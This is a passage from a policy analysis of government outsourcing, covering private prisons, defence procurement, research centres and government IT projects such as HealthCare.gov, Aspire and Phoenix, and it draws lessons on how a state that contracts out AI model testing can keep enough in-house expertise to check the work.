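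The monitors also struggled to challenge the company. One said that if the company told him it had fixed a problem, he would take that as "gospel". After a prisoner died, a reviewing doctor criticised his care, but a monitor and his supervisor decided not to issue a formal notice. The company's doctor disagreed with the reviewer, and neither official had the medical knowledge to judge between them.

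A week after its inspector general released a review in August 2016, the Justice Department announced that it would phase out its use of private prisons. The Trump administration reversed this decision in February 2017. In January 2021, President Biden ordered the department not to renew its contracts, and the Bureau of Prisons' last private prison contract ended in November 2022. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the department free to sign new contracts. None of these decisions applied to state prisons, which hold most American prisoners, or to immigration detention, which relies heavily on private companies.

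### Brazilian prisons with public wardens

The best evidence that private prisons are not always worse comes from Brazil. In *Private operation with public supervision*, Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo (2010) studied prisons where companies and officials shared the work. The government built the prison, posted armed guards outside and appointed a public warden. A company provided almost everything else, including meals, medical care, legal help and the guards inside. The company received a fixed payment based on the prison's size, regardless of how many prisoners were held there.

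Cabral and colleagues compared 13 public and privately operated prisons in the Brazilian state of Paraná from 2001 to 2006, and made case studies of one prison of each kind in the state of Bahia. The privately operated prisons generally cost less and did better on order, security and services to prisoners, even after adjusting for differences in the buildings and the people inside them. Under the theory, the lower cost is expected but the higher quality is surprising, at least for a service where cost-cutting does so much harm.

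They attribute this to the warden, who can refuse cuts that would lower quality and can recommend ending the contract. But a warden on a fixed salary has no obvious reason to do either, and the company could bribe him. The head of Mississippi's prison system went to prison for taking bribes to promote private contracting.

Cabral and colleagues suggest that wardens refuse bribes because they want to keep their jobs. Suppose a warden earns w a month and has a probability δ of staying in his post from one month to the next. If he takes a bribe and lets quality fall, there is a probability μ that the scandal costs him the job. On these assumptions he does better to refuse any bribe smaller than

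δμw/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.98, the company would have to offer about five months' pay if μ were 0.1, but only half a month's pay if μ were 0.01. The warden's presence therefore protects quality only if somebody is likely to notice when it falls.

It is hard to tell whether the public wardens made the difference, because the study has no Brazilian prisons that a company ran without one. It compares prisons that had a company and a public warden with prisons that the state ran entirely, and the companies changed other things too. They could replace staff more easily than the state could, and they could buy supplies without following its purchasing rules. Some contracts may also protect prisons from overcrowding, which would make those prisons easier to run. Justice Trends' *Building prisons for rehabilitation and efficiency in Brazil’s PPP model* reports that Brazil's public-private partnership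 contracts prohibit overcrowding, while the country had 663,906 prisoners and room for 488,951 in October 2024. These contracts may differ from the ones in Paraná.

Another Brazilian study, *Private Entrepreneurs In Public Services*, followed prisons that the state outsourced and later took back. It found no evidence that quality fell under the companies and suggested that public supervisors on site were a key reason.

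The American federal prisons also had public staff on site, so their presence alone can't be enough. The Brazilian warden was in charge of the prison and could expect to lose his job after a riot. The American monitors had a checklist, could only suggest a deduction from the company's payment, and lacked the expertise to dispute what the company's doctors told them. The comparison suggests that authority and knowledge matter more than being in the building, though the two countries' prisons are too different for it to be a proper test.

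### What carries over to AI testing

A contract for AI testing would also pay for things an official can count, and changing the unit of payment would not solve the problem. The harm in Mississippi probably came more from inexperienced guards than from the daily rate, and a testing firm on a fixed fee could similarly save money by giving the work to junior engineers. Fines would help only if they exceeded the firm's savings.

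The federal checklist is a closer parallel. An official who only checked that a firm had run its required tests could miss that the firm had put little effort into them, just as the monitors approved the health services of a prison that had no full-time doctor. Public engineers who worked alongside the firm's staff would see more, but they would need enough skill to recognise a weak test and the authority to have it redone.

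Fear of losing the job may motivate a public supervisor of AI testing less than it motivates a warden. Riots and escapes are hard to hide, but a dangerous ability that testers miss in an AI model may come to light much later or never. In the terms of the Brazilian model, μ would be low, and the supervisor would risk little by accepting poor work. A government could raise that risk by having a second team repeat some of the tests.

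Prisons are also much easier to study than AI testing. They change slowly, and there are enough of them to compare, whereas few organisations test frontier models and their methods keep changing. A government that contracts out AI testing will therefore probably have to judge its suppliers on even weaker evidence than that from Mississippi.

The Bureau of Prisons also benefited from still running most of its own prisons. Contractors held only about 12 percent of its prisoners in 2015. The bureau could compare the contractors' records with its own and send its own doctor to inspect their prisons. A state that contracted out all of its AI testing would have no results of its own to compare with the contractors' and might have nobody qualified to inspect their work. This is a reason to keep some testing in-house even if contractors do most of it.

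## Defence procurement and the loss of the buyer's own expertise

Unlike the Bureau of Prisons, defence ministries have often stopped doing the work they pay contractors to do. They buy ships and aircraft that take decades to develop, and they have handed much of the design and supervision to the companies that build them. American and British experience suggests that officials gradually lose the ability to tell good work from bad once government staff stop doing the work themselves.

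### How a buyer loses its expertise

An informed buyer is a government with enough expertise of its own to specify, supervise and judge the work it pays others to do. Much of that expertise comes from practice. An engineer who has designed ships knows where hulls tend to crack, and so which of a shipbuilder's calculations to check.

When a government first contracts out its design work, it still has experienced engineers who supervise the contractor well, so the decision looks like a success. Over time they retire or join the contractor, which now has the more interesting jobs. Their replacements learn to manage schedules and invoices but never design anything. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year and none of the replacements gain the same experience, about half of the original expertise is left after seven years and a fifth after fifteen. Many weapons programmes last longer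 than fifteen years.

Eventually the officials can't write a precise requirement or tell whether the contractor's answer to a technical question is right. This gives them a sensible reason to hand over even more work, because the contractor is better at it. The saving on salaries shows up in the budget straight away. Nobody measures the lost ability until something goes wrong, and by then the people who could have trained new engineers have left.

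### The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme

In the late 1990s, the US Coast Guard realised that many of its ships and aircraft would wear out within a few years of one another, so it decided to replace or modernise them as a single package called Deepwater. O'Rourke (2012), in *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs*, explains that the Coast Guard thought the job too big and complex for its small purchasing staff. It therefore looked for a lead systems integrator, a company that designs the whole package, selects the suppliers and supervises them on the government's behalf. In June 2002 it chose a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. GAO's *Contract Management* (2004) put the expected cost at $17 billion over 30 years and called for closer oversight of the contractor. The estimate later rose to $24 billion.

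The Coast Guard was still short of skilled staff after hiring an integrator, because it now needed people who could supervise the integrator. Skinner (2007), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in *Deepwater* that the Coast Guard had kept little control. Its engineers could only advise, and the integrator could ignore them even when they were demonstrably right. The integrator also decided which equipment to make itself and which to buy from others, although its owners sold much of it.

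The Coast Guard had helped write 1,175 design standards for the new ships. After bidders commented on the standards, it reduced 85 percent of them to guidance. Bidders could substitute their own standards, and the contract provided no way to check that these were as good. The winner could then certify its own compliance.

The first serious failure was the Coast Guard's attempt to modernise 49 old patrol boats and lengthen them from 110 to 123 feet, so that they would last until new ones arrived. The first boat returned to service in March 2004, and structural problems soon appeared. The Coast Guard stopped the work in June 2005, after spending about $96 million on eight boats, because the longer boats lacked capabilities it had needed since the September 11 attacks. In November 2006 it found more hull damage and took all eight out of service. It announced the following April that they would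 not return.

A separate inquiry, which began with a hotline complaint, found faults in the boats' equipment, according to DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007). A former Lockheed engineer had posted a video online making four allegations, two of which the inspector general confirmed. The contractor had installed hundreds of cables that were not the low-smoke type the contract required, before the Coast Guard had agreed to the change. The Coast Guard accepted and used four of the boats without knowing how dangerous the cables were. The contractor had also installed hundreds of outdoor electronic parts knowing that they didn't meet the requirements or that nobody had checked them.

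Despite these problems, the Coast Guard extended the company's contract in May 2006 by 43 months out of a possible 60, which reflected good but not excellent performance. It had already stopped the boat conversions and suspended design work on a new patrol boat. Critics complained that the contract allowed bonuses for "attitude and effort" instead of results. This is a natural mistake for a buyer that has lost its engineers, because officials can observe a contractor's attitude without understanding its designs.

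The largest new ship, the National Security Cutter, shows how unclear the requirements were. Skinner found in 2007 that its hull was too weak to last the 30 years the contract specified. Yet a later review by his office, reported in Washington Technology's *IG* (2009), found structural problems even though the contractor had met the contract's terms. Coast Guard officials had disagreed among themselves about what some of those terms meant.

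The Coast Guard still had expertise in some areas but did not always use it. Its helicopters needed new engines, and the inspector general advised letting its own repair centre manage the job, which would be quicker and cheaper. The Coast Guard refused and kept the integrator in charge. The repair centre still did the work on 72 of the first 84 helicopters, while the integrator and Lockheed received at least $46 million in fees and administrative expenses.

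GAO found in 2007 that the first Deepwater deliveries in seven of the ten classes of ships and aircraft were on or ahead of schedule. GAO and the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, both considered the use of an integrator basically valid and blamed the way the Coast Guard had written its contract. But a better contract would have needed clear requirements and independent checks, and the Coast Guard had hired an integrator because it lacked people who could provide them.

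In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced it would become the lead integrator itself. Its commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, said it had "relied too much on contractors to do the work of government". It combined its purchasing offices, hired experienced staff, wrote more detailed specifications and brought in outside bodies to check designs. It also began buying each type of ship and aircraft separately, sometimes directly from the manufacturer.

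Skinner supported the change but warned that the Coast Guard was taking the role back before it had the staff to perform it. The Coast Guard did not expect to finish rebuilding its workforce until fiscal year 2010, and it planned to spend more than $3 billion under the extended contract in the meantime. A government that contracts out AI testing and plans to bring the work back in-house if the results are poor should expect a similar gap, during which several generations of AI models could come out.

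The Coast Guard still had trouble buying ships after it took the role back. GAO's *Coast Guard Acquisitions* (2024) describes another cutter programme in which construction began before an important technology was ready, which led to a redesign and contributed to a delay of almost four years. The programme's cost has risen from $12.5 billion to $17.6 billion, according to gCaptain's *GAO Finds Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter Program Mired in Problems*. A government with its own staff in charge can notice that a design is unfinished, but officials can still decide to start building.

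### Future Combat Systems and the response of Congress

The US Army made a similar choice on a larger scale. Its Future Combat Systems programme was meant to equip combat brigades with new armoured vehicles, drones and sensors, all connected by one network. The Army doubted that it had enough skilled people to manage this, so it made Boeing the lead systems integrator, with the technology company SAIC as Boeing's partner. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the vehicles in 2009, and the Army ended the programme after spending nearly $20 billion.

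The integrator was only one of several reasons for the failure. The Army had started with immature technologies, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised doubts about whether light vehicles could survive roadside bombs. But like the Coast Guard, the Army had hired a company to make up for its lack of expertise and then had trouble judging the company's advice.

Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2008, which barred the Pentagon from awarding contracts to new lead systems integrators for major weapons from October 2010. The act also required the Pentagon to build a workforce large and skilled enough to do without them. A 2010 law imposed a similar ban on the Coast Guard, with some exceptions for work already under way. The hiring requirement is as important as the bans, because an agency without engineers will depend on its contractor even if the contractor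 isn't called a lead systems integrator. A few troubled programmes can't establish how much a buyer's competence matters in general. Statistical studies of government purchasing are a better guide to that.

### Technical data for the F-35

Even a skilled mechanic can't carry out a complex repair without drawings, manuals and instructions, which the Pentagon calls technical data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains the government's rights to this data. The government generally has unlimited rights to data from work it paid for in full, and narrower rights where a company paid. It also has unlimited rights to data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data". Major repairs often require such data, so officials and contractors disagree about what the government is entitled to.

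The Pentagon did not secure enough technical data for the F-35, a fighter aircraft built mainly by Lockheed Martin. In the past it often preferred to have contractors maintain its weapons, so it needed little data of its own. Officials also find it hard to predict early in a programme what data they will need decades later, and buying all of it is expensive. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out what F-35 data it owned, what else it needed and what that would cost. The F-35 programme released its first intellectual property strategy in July 2025.

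The consequences are most obvious in maintenance. The F-35 has serious corrosion problems that military mechanics can't repair without contractors, and there are too few contractors to do the work quickly. The official technical data that the programme office receives is often out of date, so the office pays for access to the contractors' systems to see the current versions. In 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military's repair depots could fix only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components. The reasons GAO gave included a lack of technical data, low funding priority and heavy reliance on contractors.

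This is lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays with one it would not choose again. The Pentagon could have made the data part of the competition before it chose a manufacturer. Now that the aircraft are in service, the Pentagon can buy the data only from the companies that hold it.

Two other programmes show how a buyer can use its bargaining power while it has some. When the Army wanted a new weapon system for its Stryker armoured vehicles, it favoured bidders who offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete set of data for that system. It had never managed to buy unlimited data rights for the vehicle itself, and in 2024 it awarded the original manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition. The Navy bought a full set of data for its F/A-18 fighter along with the last batch of aircraft, on specially negotiated terms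 that give the manufacturer the first chance to do some of the work.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which the aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while the share in which it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. The programme office now wants about $13.7 billion more than planned through 2031. Its new strategy includes some data costs but does not solve the wider problem of access to data.

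Nobody has established how much of the decline is due to missing data. GAO also blames shortages of spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion and software delays. The Pentagon also has no complete record of how many spare parts it has bought or where they are, though an inventory is under way. The military services are due to take over managing F-35 maintenance by October 2027, and they will inherit these gaps.

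The Pentagon also tried to pay for results. Between 2020 and 2023 it offered bonuses for keeping F-35s fully capable, but contractors could earn part of them at levels below what the services required. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the original formula also overstated Lockheed's performance. The contract for 2025 to 2028 drops this measure and rewards the supply of parts instead, with targets below the programme's own goals. Even with bonuses, the Pentagon still had to know what good performance was and how to measure it.

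An AI evaluation has its own technical data, such as the test questions, the software, the model's full answers and the notes on what the testers tried. A government that buys only a summary report can't check the work, repeat it on the next model or give the job to another firm. It could demand these records while firms are still competing for the contract. It would need a separate agreement or a legal power to get records from the developer.

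### QinetiQ and Dstl

Most of Britain's defence expertise was in one public body, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which did research, advised the Ministry of Defence on what to buy, and tested the equipment. In 2001 the ministry split DERA in two and prepared the larger part, QinetiQ, for sale. *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, describes the reasons and the results.

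Britain's Ministry of Defence had cut its research budget by more than 40 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and its research agency, DERA, was struggling to maintain its range of skills. The ministry expected a sale to bring in private investment and commercial work that would support the skills its budget no longer could. It also wanted lower prices and more freedom to pay scarce specialists. DERA's managers, who stood to gain from a sale, supplied the analysis behind the decision, and the ministry did not check it independently.

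At first the ministry favoured selling almost all of DERA. The US Department of Defense objected that some sections, such as those that collaborated with foreign laboratories, were too sensitive to privatise. The ministry then reviewed each division and kept the most sensitive areas, with about a quarter of the staff, in a new public body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest became QinetiQ. The House of Commons defence committee still thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

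Sensitivity is a reasonable test of what to keep, but it does not show what the ministry needed to judge its suppliers. QinetiQ became the ministry's main source of independent advice on purchases while also looking for work from the companies it might have to criticise. The ministry barred weapons manufacturers from bidding for a stake in QinetiQ and kept a special share that let it veto dangerous deals. It also required QinetiQ to report every potential conflict of interest. Where a conflict was real, the company had to set up a "firewall", usually separate teams with separate computers and files.

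QinetiQ reported more than 310 potential conflicts of interest in five years. It had to set up firewalls in 43 percent of cases and gave up the commercial work in another 21 percent. The ministry decided that the remaining 36 percent were not conflicts. The National Audit Office thought the system appeared to be working, but nobody outside the company and its board's compliance committee verified that the firewalls worked. The ministry had an observer on that committee.

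The ministry also gave QinetiQ a 25-year contract to run its weapons-testing ranges and facilities. The price was fixed for the first five years and open to negotiation every five years after that. From the tenth year, QinetiQ could end the contract if the two sides disagreed. Britain had no comparable supplier, so the ministry risked large price increases unless it worked out for itself what the tests should cost. The National Audit Office told it to act as an "intelligent customer", or informed buyer. Six years after the split, the ministry was still preparing the cost benchmarks for the first price review.

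The sale of QinetiQ had a similar weakness. The ministry chose the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, as its preferred buyer before agreeing the terms of the test contract, and it had not properly valued that contract. Carlyle then used the uncertainty to negotiate a lower price. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* cites an estimate that taxpayers could have received £90 million more. QinetiQ's ten most senior managers invested about £540,000, and their shares were worth £107 million when the company joined the stock market in 2006.

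The National Audit Office judged the value for money "mixed". The ministry had raised £576 million after costs and still owned shares worth £235 million. QinetiQ had become a viable business, mainly by buying companies in the United States. But the auditors could not establish whether the ministry was getting cheaper or better research, or whether greater freedom over pay had eased the shortage of specialists, although both improvements had been among the main reasons for the split. The ministry had not finished developing a way to measure research results.

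Dstl has remained inside government and has around 4,800 staff. The government plans a new defence research and evaluation organisation, but a minister told Parliament in 2025 that it had not decided what form this would take (Pollard, 2025, *Defence*). DERA is a closer parallel to a state AI institute than most defence programmes, because much of its work was testing and advice. Its history suggests that a government considering selling such a body should first decide who will check the new owner's tests and prices, and keep those people on its own staff.

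### Federally funded research and development centres

The United States uses organisations that fall between a public laboratory and a contractor. A federal agency can sponsor a research and development centre to meet a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Universities and other non-profit organisations run most of the forty or so centres, though companies help run some of the nuclear weapons laboratories. An agreement lasts up to five years, but the agency can renew it after a review, and many centres have had the same sponsor for decades.

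The centres get unusual access to government information and companies' trade secrets. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms. Companies therefore take less risk in showing their designs to a centre than to a rival. Centres also employ their own staff, so they can often pay specialists more than the civil service could.

In the 1950s the Air Force lacked the engineers to develop ballistic missiles, so it hired the company Ramo-Wooldridge to direct the other contractors. Rivals objected to a competitor seeing their work, and Congress pressed for a change. In 1960 the Air Force helped create the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that would provide technical direction but not manufacture anything.

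The best evidence for this model comes from the 1990s, when the Air Force cut back technical oversight of its space programmes, both by its own staff and by Aerospace, and gave contractors much more responsibility. Several launches failed in 1998 and 1999, and the costs of some satellite programmes rose steeply. An expert panel concluded in 2003 that the government's ability to manage space programmes had seriously eroded, and the Air Force restored much of the independent checking. The timing is consistent with the checks having been useful, but tight budgets and some new technology may also have contributed to the problems.

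Critics say long relationships make the centres complacent. The University of California ran the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory from 1943 and did not have to compete for the contract until the 2000s, after a series of security and management scandals. Commercial firms complain that centres drift into routine work that companies could do, and Congress has limited how much staff time the Pentagon may buy from its centres each year. A centre that gets nearly all its money from one agency may also hesitate to tell it that a project the agency favours is failing.

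Some people have proposed a national AI laboratory for the United States, and it could take this form. The ban on competing would matter to AI developers because they would have to show the laboratory their models and safeguards. But the sponsoring agency would need its own engineers to decide what the laboratory should test and to question its findings. Without them, the agency would depend on the laboratory much as the Coast Guard depended on its integrator, though the laboratory would have less to gain from misleading it.

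## Government IT, dependence on suppliers and the return to in-house teams

Governments depend on software suppliers even more constantly than on shipbuilders. A tax or payroll system has to change whenever the law or a pay agreement changes, so the government needs someone who understands the system for as long as it is in use. Several governments left that expertise to contractors and later paid heavily to regain it.

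### How software creates lock-in

Suppose a company runs the software that calculates a country's income tax. The rules change each year, and the company's programmers have to update the code by a deadline. They rarely have time to document every change, so after ten years the manuals no longer match the software. A rival that wanted the work would have to read the code to find out what it does, and may have no right to do so if the company owns it. The company may also store the data in a format that only its own software can read, so a new supplier would have to convert millions of records and check that none had been altered. A government can buy rights to the code and data, as it can to the technical data for a weapon, but it can't buy the knowledge that exists only in the memories of the supplier's staff, such as why the system treats one group of pensioners differently.

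A department will stay with a supplier it would not choose again as long as

(p − r)T < S + qL

where p is what it pays each year, r is what a rival would charge, T is the length of a new contract in years, S is the cost of moving, q is the chance that the move goes badly, and L is the damage if it does.

The risk of disruption can deter a government from changing IT supplier more than the cost of the move does. When the UK tax authority changed its IT supplier in 2004, it spent £75 million on procurement and transition, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs ASPIRE the re-competition of outsourced IT services*. This included some of the bidders' costs, which the authority paid to encourage competition. The total was roughly 1 percent of what the new supplier went on to charge over the ten-year contract. But by 2014 the authority was collecting about £1.4 billion a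 day, so officials had good reason to accept a high price if changing supplier might interrupt tax collection.

In-house engineers can make a move to another supplier cheaper by keeping the system documented, and safer by planning the move well. They can also estimate what a rival supplier would charge, and a department without such engineers may not know that it is overpaying.

### HealthCare.gov

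The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required online marketplaces for private health insurance. The federal government had to run one for every state that did not build its own, and it gave the job to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Federal Marketplace inadequacies in contract planning and procurement* counted 60 contracts with 33 companies. CGI Federal built the core of the system, and QSSI built the hub that checked applicants' details and the software for creating accounts.

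Nobody below the head of CMS was in charge of the whole project. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. Several said the work had been led by people in posts that were in fact vacant, and interviewees gave four different answers about which division had led it. In late 2011, the White House's chief information officer had recommended appointing a chief executive, but CMS did not do so before the launch.

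No one was fitting the parts together, so the contractors made assumptions about one another's work. QSSI did not know that every visitor would have to pass through its account software, so it planned for too few people. The site opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. That day, 250,000 people tried to use it at once, and six managed to choose an insurance plan.

CMS had also ordered the system before it knew what it needed. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) found that officials placed the main orders without knowing how many states or people the marketplace would serve. They agreed to reimburse the contractors' costs whether or not the companies finished the system. CMS's commitments for the core system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million in two and a half years. CMS paid CGI Federal for the hours it spent correcting defects, and withheld only about $267,000,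 or 2 percent, of the company's fee. Senator Tom Coburn's office, summarising GAO's findings, reported about 40 occasions on which CMS staff wrongly authorised spending, totalling over $30 million.

CMS did overrule its contractor on one technical question. It told CGI Federal to use a MarkLogic database, although CGI Federal had warned that it had little experience with the product. The database caused trouble throughout the project. CGI Federal was partly to blame because it never hired enough specialists, and QSSI, which also used the database, did not report the same problems. But CMS had few people who had worked with the database either, so it was in a poor position to dismiss the warning.

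Serious repair work began three weeks after the launch. The government put an experienced manager in charge, and the US chief technology officer recruited a small team of engineers from leading technology firms. They worked beside CMS staff and contractors, and managers assigned tasks by skill, regardless of employer. The team chose to fix the existing code instead of starting again. It also persuaded CMS to buy proper monitoring tools, because until then the engineers had often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS made QSSI the systems integrator, to coordinate the technical work. The site was working 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. By the following spring, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

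It is hard to know how much of this the outside engineers achieved, because the project gained a clear leader, more equipment and the White House's full attention at the same time. The engineers did not end CMS's dependence on contractors or the growth in costs. Accenture replaced CGI Federal in January 2014 on a $91 million contract, which had grown to over $175 million by June. But CMS now had people who could find a fault and tell whether a contractor had fixed it. The Coast Guard had lacked such people when it hired an integrator for Deepwater.

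### Aspire and the UK tax authority

In 2004 Capgemini won a ten-year contract, Aspire, to supply IT to the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). The contract came to cover 84 percent of HMRC's technology spending. The service was good. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) found few serious failures, and the working time each employee lost to IT faults fell from 2,736 minutes a year to 387 over six years.

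HMRC had much less control over the cost. It had assumed £4.1 billion when it compared bids, but the auditors expected it to have spent £10.4 billion by 2017. The increase consisted of £1.0 billion to merge in the customs service's systems, £3.0 billion for wider scope and more ambitious projects, and £2.3 billion for a three-year extension. HMRC gave all this work to Capgemini and its subcontractors without testing the market for any significant part, although comparisons showed it had paid more than the market rate. The main suppliers made £1.2 billion in profit by March 2014.

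HMRC had also weakened its own position. When ministers cut its budget, it traded away long-term protections for immediate savings from the suppliers. Between 2007 and 2009 it gave up its rights to share in unexpectedly high profits and to put services out to competition. Until 2012 it relied so heavily on the suppliers' technical knowledge that it could not manage the contract well. The National Audit Office concluded that in any contract the client must keep enough independent expertise to challenge the supplier.

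HMRC then tried to leave the Aspire contract. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) describes an outline agreement in December 2014 to end every Aspire service by June 2017. Two months later, another department announced that it would extend its own IT contract. Capgemini took this to mean that the government had relaxed its policy against extensions, and demanded extensions of its own before it would hand over other services early. HMRC had to give way to this hold-up. It let Capgemini and Fujitsu keep five services until 2020, put five out to competition and took eight in-house. HMRC expected the programme, which had a budget of £700 million, to save about £200 million a year.

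HMRC's own account, in OECD OPSI's *The Columbus Programme*, describes an exit that finished on time with "huge savings". HMRC took control of its systems but still depended on the old suppliers. In 2020 it launched a programme to split its five main contracts into 30, and Data Center Dynamics reported that Capgemini, Fujitsu and Accenture were still winning work. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, HMRC gave Capgemini a new contract of three to five years to continue maintaining critical old applications.

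The government continued to depend on Fujitsu even though it had a strong reason to drop the company. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of innocent people using faulty data from Fujitsu's Horizon software. PublicTechnology's *Government aims to quickly and securely remove Fujitsu across Whitehall* (2025) reported that HMRC extended a Fujitsu contract for £220 million in June 2025 because it had not yet managed to move out of three data centres that the company hosts.

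### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's experience shows that putting public officials in charge of a project does not ensure that they will manage it well. The government began its Phoenix payroll project in 2009 at an initial cost of C$309 million, according to iNFOnews' *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*. IBM adapted a commercial payroll product, and Phoenix went live in 2016. It soon paid many public servants too little, too much or nothing. An audit in 2018 found that officials had dropped important functions and cancelled a pilot to stay within budget and on schedule. The government had also cut the jobs of hundreds of experienced pay advisers before it knew whether the software worked. They understood the pay rules and could have corrected many of the errors.

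Ten years later the government still has a backlog of pay transactions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (March 2026) counted over 233,000 outstanding transactions in September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 people. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that the department reduced the number by 412,000, or 65 percent, between the peak in January 2018 and March 2026, which implies that about 220,000 remained.

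Phoenix's replacement, a system from Dayforce, has a contract worth almost C$351 million over ten years, but the full switch will cost an estimated C$4.2 billion, more than 13 times the original price of Phoenix. A senator pointed out in the Senate of Canada's *Phoenix Pay System* (2026) that this estimate excludes what individual departments will spend on moving. Auditor General Karen Hogan called the estimate "rough" and expects the true cost to be higher, according to the Global Payroll Association's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system*.

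Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* notes that Hogan's audit also found officials were so far managing the project in a way that should deliver accurate pay and value for money. But the government has done little to simplify its pay rules, so it is customising Dayforce at an extra cost of almost C$4 million a year. A future supplier would have to reproduce each customised rule, and the contract can run for 20 years. In January 2026 the government cut about three years from the schedule. It now expects every department to have moved by March 2031, as Global News reported. If it moves them before clearing the old errors, it may carry those errors into the new system.

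### What a competent buyer is worth

These cases suggest that a buyer's competence matters, but auditors tend to examine projects that have already gone wrong. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction work between 2010 and 2015. The contracts came from 96 bureaus, the units that make up federal agencies. The study measures competence with a survey that asks federal employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work.

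Comparing the contract results of more and less competent bureaus is misleading, because the most competent bureaus buy the most difficult things. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings but worse delays and cost overruns than the Justice Department and Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. Decarolis and colleagues therefore used employee deaths, which should change a bureau's competence without changing what it is buying. One measure was whether a bureau had lost at least one white-collar employee aged 49 or under who earned $50,000 or more. The other was whether any of its white-collar staff had died that year in the state where the contractor was working. After such deaths, bureaus had lower competence ratings and worse contract results. If deaths affect contracts only by making the bureau less competent, comparing the sizes of these two changes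 gives the effect of competence on contract results.

The table shows the estimated effect of raising competence by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between bureaus.

| Outcome | Average contract | Effect of greater competence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 242 days | 23 percent less |
| Cost overrun | $360,000 | 29 percent less |
| Renegotiations | 2.5 | 1.3 fewer |

If every bureau were as competent as the one at the 90th percentile, a NASA research centre in Ohio, the government would save about $2.6 billion a year in overruns on these contracts. Deaths of officials did more damage while the bureau was still designing the contract than after the award. Competence also mattered more in bureaus that bought complex things.

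The estimates are less reliable than they look, though their direction is more credible than their exact size. An employee is more likely to die in any given year at a large bureau, and the main analysis controls for how much a bureau buys but not for how many people it employs. The estimates may therefore partly reflect bureau size. When Decarolis and colleagues compared each bureau with itself over time, they found no significant effect, but this test was weak because competence changed so little in six years.

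Bureaus whose staff cooperated well had the highest competence ratings, and those ratings correlated more strongly with cooperation than with recruitment of skilled people. This is only a correlation between survey answers, but it is consistent with what happened at HealthCare.gov, where policy officials and the officials managing the technical work did not know what the other group was doing.

Having enough staff matters too. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*, studied 1,970 research contracts that the US Air Force Research Laboratory awarded between 2005 and 2012. They used the gap between the number of purchasing staff who could retire and the number who did to find changes in workload that managers had not planned. One more contracting officer, with the budget and number of contracts unchanged, raised the chance that a contract led to a patent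 by 2.5 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average. That effect is too large to take literally, since one more officer increased staff by only 3 percent. Patents are also a crude measure of useful research.

When procurement officers have heavy workloads, the results of small and inexperienced firms suffer, but those of large, experienced firms do not. Giuffrida and Raiteri infer that overworked officers give contractors poorer guidance, and that experienced firms can manage without good guidance. An understaffed buyer may therefore find that only its established suppliers perform well, which gives it a reason to keep hiring them.

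### Digital teams inside government

Britain created the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 to bring designers and engineers back into government. The team replaced hundreds of official websites with one, GOV.UK, and could stop other departments from signing large IT contracts. Public auditors reported in 2017 that these controls had saved an estimated £1.3 billion over five years, but that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as it grew. In-house teams can also misjudge demand as badly as contractors. Verify, GDS's system for proving identity online, had 3.6 million users in early 2019, when the plan had been for 25 million by 2020.

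The United States set up two teams in 2014. The US Digital Service, in the White House, grew out of the HealthCare.gov rescue and sent small groups of engineers into agencies with urgent problems. The other, 18F, belonged to the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of government. Agencies paid 18F to build software or help them write better contracts and choose suppliers.

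In a 2016 GAO survey, most agencies that had used the teams were satisfied, though GAO also found that the teams did too little to measure their results. The General Services Administration's inspector general was harsher, finding that 18F had lost $31.7 million since its launch, partly because its staff spent too much time on work that nobody paid for, and that it had ignored security rules. The loss is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a team that talks an agency out of a bad contract may save a lot of money and earn very little. But 18F had not measured such savings well, so it couldn't use them to defend itself.

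In January 2025 President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, and many of its original staff resigned or lost their jobs. American policy lets each agency decide which of its functions are critical, and on 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, calling it "non-critical".

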